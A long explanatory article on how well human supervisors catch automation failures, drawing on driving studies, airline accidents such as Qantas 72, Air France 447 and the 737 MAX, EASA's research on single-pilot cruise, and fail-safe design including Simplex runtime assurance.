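Even a supervisor who understands the failure may not have enough time to correct it. In June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into another, killing nine people. *Making Automation Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, reported that the causes may have been a computer malfunction and the operator's inability to brake quickly enough by hand.

The best measurements of takeover time come from studies of drivers. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over in a little under three seconds on average. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed them down. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 300 feet in three seconds. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite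 a common estimate that a driver has only 1.5 to 2 seconds to perceive, comprehend and respond to a hazard.

An average takeover time is a poor basis for design, because many drivers are slower than average. It also covers only the time until the driver first brakes or steers, and regaining good control of the car can take longer. Participants in an experiment usually know that a takeover is likely, unlike drivers on an ordinary commute. A pilot woken from rest must also overcome sleep inertia.

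Most of these studies also warn the driver, but a real failure may come without a warning. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that people responded quickly to obvious events such as a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead. But they often failed to react when the automation itself failed while the car was moving slowly, because nothing in front of the car showed them that anything was wrong.

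### Which skills fade?

A person who responds to a failure in time must also remember how to do the job. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising an instrument failure.

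The sample was only sixteen pilots, but the finding complicates the usual worry that pilots can no longer fly. Hand-flying is a well-learned physical skill and seems to last, while the skills needed to understand a failure fade. A pilot could therefore pass a test of manual flying and still be a weak backup.

### Does better automation make the backup worse?

John D. Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, has said that improving automation makes catastrophic failures harder to guard against, according to Communications of the ACM. The experiments suggest several reasons. As failures become rarer, people want more evidence before they respond to one. They check a consistent machine less often, particularly when they have other work. If the machine also takes over decisions, they lose track of what is happening and get less practice making those decisions.

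All of this can be true while the system as a whole becomes safer. What matters to a passenger is the number of failures that nobody catches:

uncaught failures = failures of the machine × share that the supervisor misses

Kosovicheva and colleagues ran another experiment in which hazards appeared in either 10% or 1% of clips. People missed 36.6% of the hazards when they were common and 56.9% when they were rare. But because rare hazards gave people fewer chances to miss one, total misses were still much lower, at about six per 1,000 clips compared with about 37.

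A supervisor who misses 20% of failures can get at most five times worse, by missing all of them. If the machine becomes more than five times as reliable, fewer failures will go uncaught even if the supervisor catches none. A modest improvement in the machine is therefore more dangerous than a large one, because the supervisor's decline could cancel it out. This calculation assumes that the remaining failures are no more severe than the old ones, which may be wrong if engineers have fixed the easy faults and left the ones that nobody foresaw.

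It is hard to say how far a supervisor's performance falls in real work. Laboratory sessions last minutes or hours, the participants are often novices, and failures are much more frequent than on an airliner. Professionals have better training and much more at stake, which should help them. But they may go years without seeing a serious failure, which no experiment has reproduced.

Experts are also subject to the rare-target effect. The wartime radar observers were trained, and researchers have found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity is probably not the only cause, since tumours and concealed weapons are hard to see however often they appear.

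### What helps?

Warning people that observers often miss rare hazards does not seem to help. In one experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues gave half the participants this warning and urged them to look carefully, but it had no significant effect on how many hazards they missed.

Practice has better support, provided it covers the right skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators should occasionally take manual control, or train in a simulator if that is impractical. The results from Casner and colleagues imply that pilots should practise navigating and diagnosing faults without automation, not just hand-flying, which had faded least. Practice with frequent signals may also help people detect rare ones. Several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who had trained with frequent signals did better on later tests, whether the signals in those tests were frequent or rare.

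Another approach is to insert artificial faults among the real ones, so that failures seem less rare. Many countries require airport scanners to do this. The scanner projects a fictitious weapon into the image of a real bag and immediately notifies the screener if they have found it. Authorities use the results mainly to train screeners and to identify those who need more training, but the inserted threats might also improve detection directly.

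In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, significantly increased the share of Ts that students found in the real trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also searched a little longer before deciding there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76.

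Later experiments by Becker and colleagues found that the method's benefit depended on how often the inserted targets matched the real ones, and seemed to come from making that kind of target appear more common. Artificial faults should therefore help supervisors catch faults that the designers already know about, but they offer much less protection against unforeseen failures, which are the main reason for keeping a person there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reported that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

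Carmakers have mostly chosen to monitor the driver. Older systems check for pressure on the steering wheel, and newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's head or eyes. Cameras are better at catching inattention. In tests by the American Automobile Association in 2022, camera-based systems warned a driver who was looking down about 50 seconds sooner than steering-wheel systems did.

Warnings change drivers' behavior, but not always as designers intend. In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot who drove about 12,000 miles with it and set off 3,858 attention warnings. Over time they learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also became quicker to take their hands off the wheel again once a warning stopped. The system measured attention mainly through the steering wheel, and drivers might have found it harder to satisfy one that used a good camera.

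A camera can show that a driver is facing the road, but not that the driver has understood what is there. Search experiments suggest that this difference matters. Becker and colleagues describe attempts to use an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. The feedback did not make their searches more thorough or reduce the rare-target effect. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Driver monitoring probably prevents the worst lapses, such as long phone use, but does less for a driver who is watching the road and expects nothing to happen.

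The remaining remedy is to hand tasks back and forth between person and computer so that people stay involved. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 people work on tracking, gauge-monitoring and fuel-management tasks in ten-minute blocks. The computer took over one task for a block and then returned it. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. People showed no lasting loss of performance when they resumed the task they had given up, but they were less good at monitoring a task while the computer was running it. When asked afterwards about small errors built into the automation, participants reported noticing 50% of them in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

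## Why do airliners still carry two pilots?

Accident investigations provide the best evidence of what happens when an experienced airline crew faces a serious failure. The sample is skewed, because investigators mostly study flights that ended badly. But they can often establish to the second what the aircraft did, what the pilots could see and how long they had to respond.

### Qantas 72: false data and a sudden dive

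On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers. Three identical units measured its airspeed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

At 12:40 local time, one of the three units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

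Airbus had designed the flight control computers to cope with one bad unit. The computers compared all three angles of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. But a second spike arriving just as the 1.2 seconds ran out could get through, and one did two minutes after the trouble began. The computers responded as if the wing were close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

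The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

The pilots could not have predicted the dive, because the faulty unit labelled its false air data as valid and no message identified the problem. They returned the aircraft to 37,000 feet, worked through the failure messages and concluded that it might dive again. They then diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

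The investigators thought it very unlikely that the design flaw could have led to anything worse, so the crew probably did not save the aircraft from the dive itself. They helped afterwards by flying without the autopilot and deciding to land early when they could not tell which warnings were true. That decision might have been difficult to automate, particularly if the automatic backup relied on the same data.

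The flaw in the algorithm went undetected through peer review, a safety assessment, simulation and testing. The dive was the only one known to have resulted from it in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. The underlying fault in the measuring unit had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, but it caused no dive on the other two flights. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

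### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

Another A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It carried three pilots because the flight was long, and the captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The flight controls also switched to a mode with less protection against a stall.

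The automation returned control to the pilots, as designed, because its speed readings were no longer reliable. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
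| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again. |
| 45 seconds | The other copilot starts calling the captain. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 263 seconds | The recordings end. |

The original fault made the left-hand display wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft had been flying normally before that, and it would probably have kept flying normally if the pilots had held its attitude and engine power roughly constant. Instead it climbed, lost speed and stalled.

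The crew could see that the speed readings were wrong, but not why. They could hear the stall warning but never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Later the warning became misleading. As the fall steepened, the computers rejected the speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying finally pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

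Having a second pilot helped for a few seconds. He noticed that the aircraft was climbing and repeatedly told the pilot flying to descend, and that pilot lowered the nose. But neither of them identified the stall. The second pilot later took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without announcing it. Near the end, both were moving their sidesticks at the same time.

The fault had been foreseen. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous six months. AVweb also reports that Airbus and Air France had known the probes were deficient, and that work to replace them had begun two days before the crash. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, had examined earlier icing events and decided not to make replacement mandatory.

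### The 737 MAX: software that kept pushing the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. The company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

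MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If that sensor read too high, the software lowered the nose for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, began to lower the nose. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew could see and feel what the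 aircraft was doing but had never heard of the system causing it, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The same aircraft had shown the same fault the evening before. That crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed the aircraft by hand and flew on to Jakarta. Press reports credited an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit with working out what to do. Having a third person with no other duties may have made the difference, but the crews may also have differed in other ways.

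Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told pilots how to respond, and the crew switched off the trim motor less than a minute after MCAS first activated. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

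Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this response without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. A congressional investigation later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Boeing was in effect relying on the crew as the backup for a design that depended on one sensor. After regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once per event.

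These accidents don't show how many pilots an airliner needs. Both 737 MAX crews had two pilots, and two were in the cockpit of Air France 447 when the trouble began. Better automation might have prevented all three crashes, for example by holding the Air France aircraft steady for half a minute while the airspeed readings recovered. But the automation failed first each time, in ways that its designers either had not foreseen or had left the crew to handle.

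### Failures that crews handle without an accident

Accident reports leave out the flights on which something broke and the crew dealt with it. In 2013, a working group of American regulators and industry experts estimated, partly from cockpit observations, that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. NASA researchers later applied that share to 244 million airline flights over ten years, which gave roughly 49 million flights with a malfunction. They compared this with some 310 accidents in which human error might have played a part, a ratio of about 157,000 to one.

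The ratio helps correct the habit of counting only human mistakes, but it does not mean that pilots prevented 49 million accidents. Most malfunctions are minor, and a checklist, a maintenance note or a simple automatic response would deal with many of them. Nobody knows how many would have ended in a crash without a crew.

Evidence about pilots who fall ill comes closer to testing directly whether a second pilot makes flights safer. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. In on-demand commercial flying, such as charters, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

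The comparison is not controlled, since the charter aircraft were generally smaller and less automated. Some small aircraft can also now land themselves if the pilot stops responding. Even so, 51 recoveries in 51 cases is an impressive record for a backup.

Pilots become completely incapacitated less than once per million flight hours. Milder impairment seems to be much more common. In one survey, European pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The questionnaire did not define the term, and the answers probably include many cases of ordinary tiredness.

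### The proposal to leave one pilot alone in cruise

According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Smaller propeller aircraft may fly with one. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say one of the main reasons for the difference is the size of the possible loss. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people as a small aircraft, so the same probability of a crash produces a far greater expected loss.

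On long flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed a cheaper arrangement called *extended minimum-crew operations*, or eMCO. Two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. A possible later step, *single-pilot operations*, would leave only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

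A short version of eMCO already exists. European guidance allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. Hilditch (2020) followed 44 pilots at one long-haul airline and found that they took such naps on 46% of 239 flights. These naps are a response to unexpected tiredness, and the sleeping pilot stays in the cockpit. Under eMCO, one pilot would be alone at the controls for planned periods of 120 to 150 minutes, and the other might sleep in a separate rest area.

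EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Their researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator trials. They then went through a list of situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the results together.

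### What went wrong in the A350 trial

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit, and the first officer, or in one crew a second captain, flew alone. The captain who had left waited nearby, awake, and returned two or three minutes after the lone pilot called. The returning captain then had to sit for the rest of a 15-minute recovery period without touching the controls or joining in decisions.

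In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill near Portugal. The cabin crew reported that the passenger was getting worse, then better, then much worse, while the weather closed Lisbon airport. One pilot, flying alone, chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The two pilots caught the mistake only after the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together, and they changed the destination to Faro.

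The correction took only a few minutes of flight time. If the crew had discovered the closure on the approach to Lisbon, they would have had to find another airport under much more pressure. This case is the study's clearest example of a colleague's value, but lone pilots were not the only ones to make the mistake. The captain of another crew, who had returned early, also chose Lisbon at first because he had missed the notice about the airport, though that crew eventually chose Rabat.

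The second scenario was a double hydraulic failure over the North Atlantic. Lone pilots rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the medical emergency. Ratings ranged from zero to the maximum of 10, with two pilots at each extreme. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed because an alarm sounded. Several said the job would have been much harder in an older, less automated aircraft.

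Across the 18 flights, the lone pilot began a diversion eight times without waiting for the captain to return fully, and in four of those cases the crew later changed the destination. Decisions made by two people were not always clearly better, though. With both hydraulic systems out, three crews omitted reverse thrust from their landing calculations, which ruled out the nearby airports and pointed to London, about an hour further away. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the omission was caution or an oversight.

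Most captains also broke the 15-minute rule. Five of nine in the medical scenario and six of nine in the hydraulic one helped early, typically with calculations or decisions. Pilots called the waiting period artificial, and a captain responsible for the aircraft would understandably not wait during an emergency. But a safety case that depends on a groggy pilot doing nothing for 15 minutes would rely on a rule that most of these captains ignored. Their early help also made the lone pilots' work easier, so the workload ratings may be too low.

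### Waking up to an engine fire

In the other trial, which tested real sleep, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier put five crews in an A320 simulator at six in the morning after three to four hours' sleep (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, 2025). The captain flew while the first officer slept in the other seat, wearing electrodes on the face to record it.

An airport closure interrupted the sleep after 67 minutes for three crews, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours of sleep, and their engine caught fire 40 minutes later. The researchers timed each crew's response.

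| Average time after the fire warning | Sleeper awake for about an hour (2 crews) | Sleeper awake for about four minutes (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

There was no discernible difference on the urgent steps. The gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues do not consider clearing the warning time-critical. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as well as he could.

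This is modest evidence for eMCO. An engine fire is a well-practised emergency with a fixed checklist, and the alarm probably helped people wake up. The two interrupted sleepers with usable recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep. Earlier research suggests that *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. It may impair unfamiliar decisions more than memorised drills, but the trial did not test this.

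The pilot left on duty may be the larger problem. Four of the five lone captains reported high fatigue, and several of the pilots flying alone believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They had slept little beforehand and could not drink coffee during the test, which probably made them more tired, but early starts are part of airline work. One captain pointed out that, in an emergency, a tired, bored pilot could have to work with one who had just woken up.

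### What the second pilot does

*Cross-checking* means that each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. If a controller gives a new heading, the pilot flying may repeat it correctly over the radio and then enter a different number. A colleague who heard the instruction can catch the error. Before an irreversible action such as shutting down a burning engine, the second pilot confirms that it is the right engine.

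Like other kinds of redundancy, cross-checking helps less when the same conditions confuse both pilots, as they did on Air France 447. Software can make some predictable checks, such as comparing a landing calculation with the runway length. But Zon and Roelen concluded that current technology cannot check every task and decision, and a pilot checking their own work is prone to repeat the mistake.

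The second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In a 1971 simulation study, pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. A machine replacing the second pilot would have to match that. The result is old and the detection was not especially fast, but a colleague can notice sweating, closed eyes or odd remarks and then ask a question.

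EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* found no single instrument that can detect every kind of incapacitation. Existing systems raise an alarm if the pilot has not touched any controls for a set time, but a healthy pilot may not need to touch them during cruise. A trial of one such system with 28 pilots found that it would need other measures, such as eye movements, to detect fatigue reliably. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would often be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

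Supporters of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, can reasonably argue that a pilot's incapacitation need not cause a crash. The autopilot could keep the aircraft level while the resting pilot woke up and returned to the cockpit. An accident would usually require an incapacitation and a serious malfunction within the same half hour, which is extremely rare if the two are independent.

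When one pilot flies while the other sleeps, their failures are not always independent. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the lone pilot must put on an oxygen mask, and the sleeper must wake up, understand the alarm and do the same. Zon and Roelen were unsure whether that is feasible. Loss of pressure could thus disable both pilots unless the aircraft descends automatically, which some aircraft can already do.

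Timing matters in other emergencies too. The captain of Air France 447 took 52 seconds to return to the cockpit after the first call, and by then the stall was deep. A sleeping pilot would rarely be quicker, so the lone pilot or the automation would have to handle any failure that becomes unrecoverable within a minute or two.

The most ordinary obstacle is the need to use the toilet. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks. A pilot who cannot wait would have to leave the controls to someone still groggy from sleep.

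### How much does the study prove?

Zon and Roelen concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" with normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". Their conclusion is about missing evidence. They did not measure a higher accident rate and had no means of doing so.

Both trials were too small to detect the rare failures that matter most for an airliner. The sleep researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions of the test, but recruitment was difficult, and with five crews flying one version each they could not run a statistical comparison. Niedermeier and Buch describe their results as qualitative and warn against using them to estimate how often any hazard would occur. Trials this small can still show that a type of mistake is possible.

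The manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they intend to install, so the researchers could not judge how well a new cockpit would support the handover briefing or detect an incapacitated pilot. They mostly tested a new way of working in existing cockpits, and a cockpit designed for one pilot might do better. But the manufacturers are asking for the change and hold the missing information, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the proof.

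The pilot survey has a different weakness. The researchers distributed it through airlines and unions when many pilots already opposed the proposal, and people with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer. Of the 6,645 complete responses, 6,300 had useful information about incapacitation. Fatigue was the most common type, mentioned in 39% of the answers that described one, ahead of stomach illness at 28%. These figures reflect how many pilots mentioned a problem, not how often it happened.

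### Who wants the change?

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems and procedures can make up for the absence of the second pilot. EASA notes that Airbus already offers automatic emergency descents and automatic collision avoidance, and claims to have an autopilot that keeps working through system failures. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest, since an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long routes would appeal to airlines.

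The saving is uncertain. Zon and Roelen expected higher equipment and training costs, and little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on how long crews may work. Some pilots in the A350 trial feared that regulators would do this. If a long flight were legal only because each pilot had slept on the way, waking one early could mean that the flight could not legally reach its destination, so the lone pilot would have a strong reason to wait. First officers already felt awkward about waking a captain for what might turn out to be nothing.

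Pilot unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, want at least two rested and qualified pilots on the flight deck throughout. They have jobs to protect, and their members would be the ones flying alone, but the trials support their main safety objection, the loss of cross-checking.

EASA has reasons both to favor eMCO and to be cautious about it. It took up the question after manufacturers approached it, and the stated aim of its rulemaking task is a framework that would allow eMCO, provided that it is at least as safe as flying with two pilots. But EASA would bear much of the blame if it approved the change and the change then failed.

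In June 2025 EASA accepted the researchers' conclusion, but only for current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. Gilbert reported this as a pause in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. EASA has since directed its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. The two-pilot rule stays in place, and EASA will consider whether the new systems could support a smaller crew only after they have proved beneficial on flights with two pilots.

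That order lets airlines gain experience with the technology while keeping both pilots, without exposing passengers to the risks of removing one. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because if the second pilot catches an error first, nobody learns whether the software would have caught it. Airlines would need to record which errors the software and the second pilot each detected, and which of them detected each error first. Even a good record would not cover a lone pilot's fatigue or a sleeping pilot's return to duty, since neither occurs in the same form when two pilots are awake.

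## Why is it hard to make an automated system fail safely?

If a person cannot catch every failure in time, the machine needs a fallback. A *fail-safe* system stops its normal function and goes to a safe state when something breaks, like a railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks. A *fail-operational* system keeps working, usually because it has spare equipment. The systems that land airliners in very low visibility work this way. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, the standards for them require double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. *Graceful degradation* means losing functions step by step after a fault while staying safe.

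Failing safe is usually the cheapest of these to build, but it requires somewhere safe to stop.

### Where can the system stop?

It is relatively easy to make a lift fail safely. Springs apply its brake and an electric current holds the brake off, so a power cut stops the lift. The passengers may have a long and unpleasant wait, but waiting does not put them in more danger unless the building is on fire.

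A car that stops on a motorway will no longer drive into something, but another vehicle may drive into it. An exit or a hard shoulder would be better, but it may be a mile away, and the failure may have affected the sensors, steering or brakes the car needs to get there. The term "minimal risk condition" makes this difficulty easy to miss. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the standard for driving automation uses the term to mean only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the lowest available.

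An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Light aircraft made by Cirrus carry a parachute for the whole plane, which the company credits with saving 270 lives since 2002. Airliners have nothing similar, so their flight controls have to keep working in some form until the plane lands.

### From fault to fallback

A fallback must detect the fault, work out what still functions, choose a reduced mode, switch to it, stay in it, and return to normal operation when that is safe.

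A fault is easiest to detect when a part stops sending data. It is harder to detect when the part sends plausible but wrong numbers, as on Qantas 72. A system can also fail when nothing has broken. Koopman notes that investigators of a 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco identified no hardware or software failure, because the design did not cover the situation. Engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*, and a monitor that checks only for broken parts will not detect it.

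When something fails, an automated system must work out which of its parts are still reliable, largely from sensors that may themselves be faulty. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Three sensors allow a majority vote, but two sensors blocked by the same icing can outvote the one that still works.

The right fallback mode depends on what has happened. A robotaxi should clear the lane after scraping another car, but it should not move at all if someone is lying under it. The sensor readings from the two collisions may look alike.

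The new controller takes over while the system is moving, perhaps halfway through a turn, so it has to start from wherever the old one left off. This is particularly hard for a person. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the crew of Air France 447 as startled by an unexpected and unfamiliar situation when they had to take over from the automation.

A reduced mode may also be safe only for a short time. Backup batteries run down, and a car stopped in a traffic lane is safe only if every driver approaching from behind notices it.

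Even returning to normal operation after a fault can cause an accident. Qantas Flight 72 dived because its computers went back to using live data just as another false reading arrived. A longer wait might have excluded that reading, but the computers would also have used an old value for longer.

### Airbus's control laws

On Airbus's modern airliners, the pilot moves a sidestick and computers translate the movement into commands for the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a *control law*. In *normal law*, the computers also prevent the pilot from taking the aircraft outside its limits. An A330 pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or raise the nose beyond 30 degrees, even by moving the stick as far as it goes.

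When equipment fails, the aircraft switches to a simpler control law with fewer protections. The table summarizes the description of the A330 in *Flight Control Laws*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary.

| Law | Examples of what triggers it | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The usual state | Limits on angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and *load factor* (the g-forces on the structure) |
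| Alternate 1 | A fault in one elevator or one air data unit | Load factor and bank limits, with weaker protection against excessive speed. No automatic stall protection |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air data units or two inertial units; both engines stopped | Load factor limit, and in some cases the weaker speed protection |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary flight computers or all three inertial units | None. The control surfaces follow the sidestick directly |
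| Mechanical backup | A temporary loss of all electrical power | None. The pilots have only the rudder and the pitch trim |

The A330 has five flight control computers, and any one of them can fly the aircraft in direct law. The mechanical backup needs no computer, but it is meant only to keep the aircraft level while the crew restart the others.

Airbus (2023) states that the protections of normal law survive any single system failure and can lapse only after certain combinations of failures. This seems to conflict with SKYbrary's list, in which a single elevator fault triggers alternate law 1. Airbus may have been simplifying, or the two sources may count failures differently.

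When the air data is unreliable, designers have good reason to take away the computers' power to overrule the pilot. A protection that acts on false data can endanger passengers, as happened on Qantas 72. But without that protection, the pilot can stall the aircraft, and has poor information to fly by. The crew of Air France 447 stalled their A330 in these conditions, even though its controls had degraded gracefully in the engineering sense that they still responded to every command.

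Airbus reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with these protections. Newer aircraft also have better displays, engines and warnings, so the protections probably did not cause the whole drop. Given its size, though, they seem to prevent far more accidents than they cause.

Boeing made a different choice for the 777. Its computers make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it. When the three main computers cannot work normally, they switch to a secondary mode that uses simpler calculations and lacks the autopilot and these protections. If all three fail, the pilot's commands go straight to the control surfaces.

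### Taking over before it is too late

These control laws mainly handle equipment failures. They help less when a complicated program is running as written but issuing bad commands. The *Simplex* architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use such a program without having to prove it reliable. Engineers often call the general approach *runtime assurance*.

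A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one does the normal work and may be too complicated for anyone to verify, as machine-learning systems usually are. The simple one can do little more than keep the system safe, for instance by braking to a halt, but it is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A monitor chooses between them by comparing the system's current state with the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the simple controller could still prevent an accident. The complex controller stays in control as long as the system will remain inside the set until the next check. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

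A car shows why the switch has to come early. Suppose the simple controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. From a speed of v, the car stops in:

distance = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 6)

At 30 m/s (67 mph), this is 15 + 75 = 90 metres. The car is in a recoverable state only if its sensors can confirm that at least 90 metres of road ahead are clear. If fog cuts reliable sensing to 60 metres, the speed has to satisfy:

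0.5v + v²/12 = 60, so v = 24 m/s

The car must therefore slow to 24 m/s (54 mph). That is graceful degradation, because the passengers lose some time but not the journey.

Now suppose the car is still doing 30 m/s when it enters the fog, and a stationary lorry appears 60 metres ahead. The car covers 15 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 45 metres, so it hits the lorry at about 19 m/s, or 42 mph. Braking at the last moment cannot prevent the collision, however reliable the brakes are. Even at full braking, the car needs 42 metres to slow from 30 to 24 m/s, so the monitor has to respond to the fog before the car reaches it.

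The recoverable set is correct only if the assumptions behind it are. On a wet road that allows braking at 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 30 m/s is 165 metres, and the safe speed in the same fog is about 17.5 m/s. If the designer always assumes a wet road, the car will drive more slowly than it needs to on dry ones, but if the designer assumes a dry road, the monitor will sometimes approve a speed from which the car cannot stop in time. The formula also holds only if nobody steps out from the side and nothing is coming the other way.

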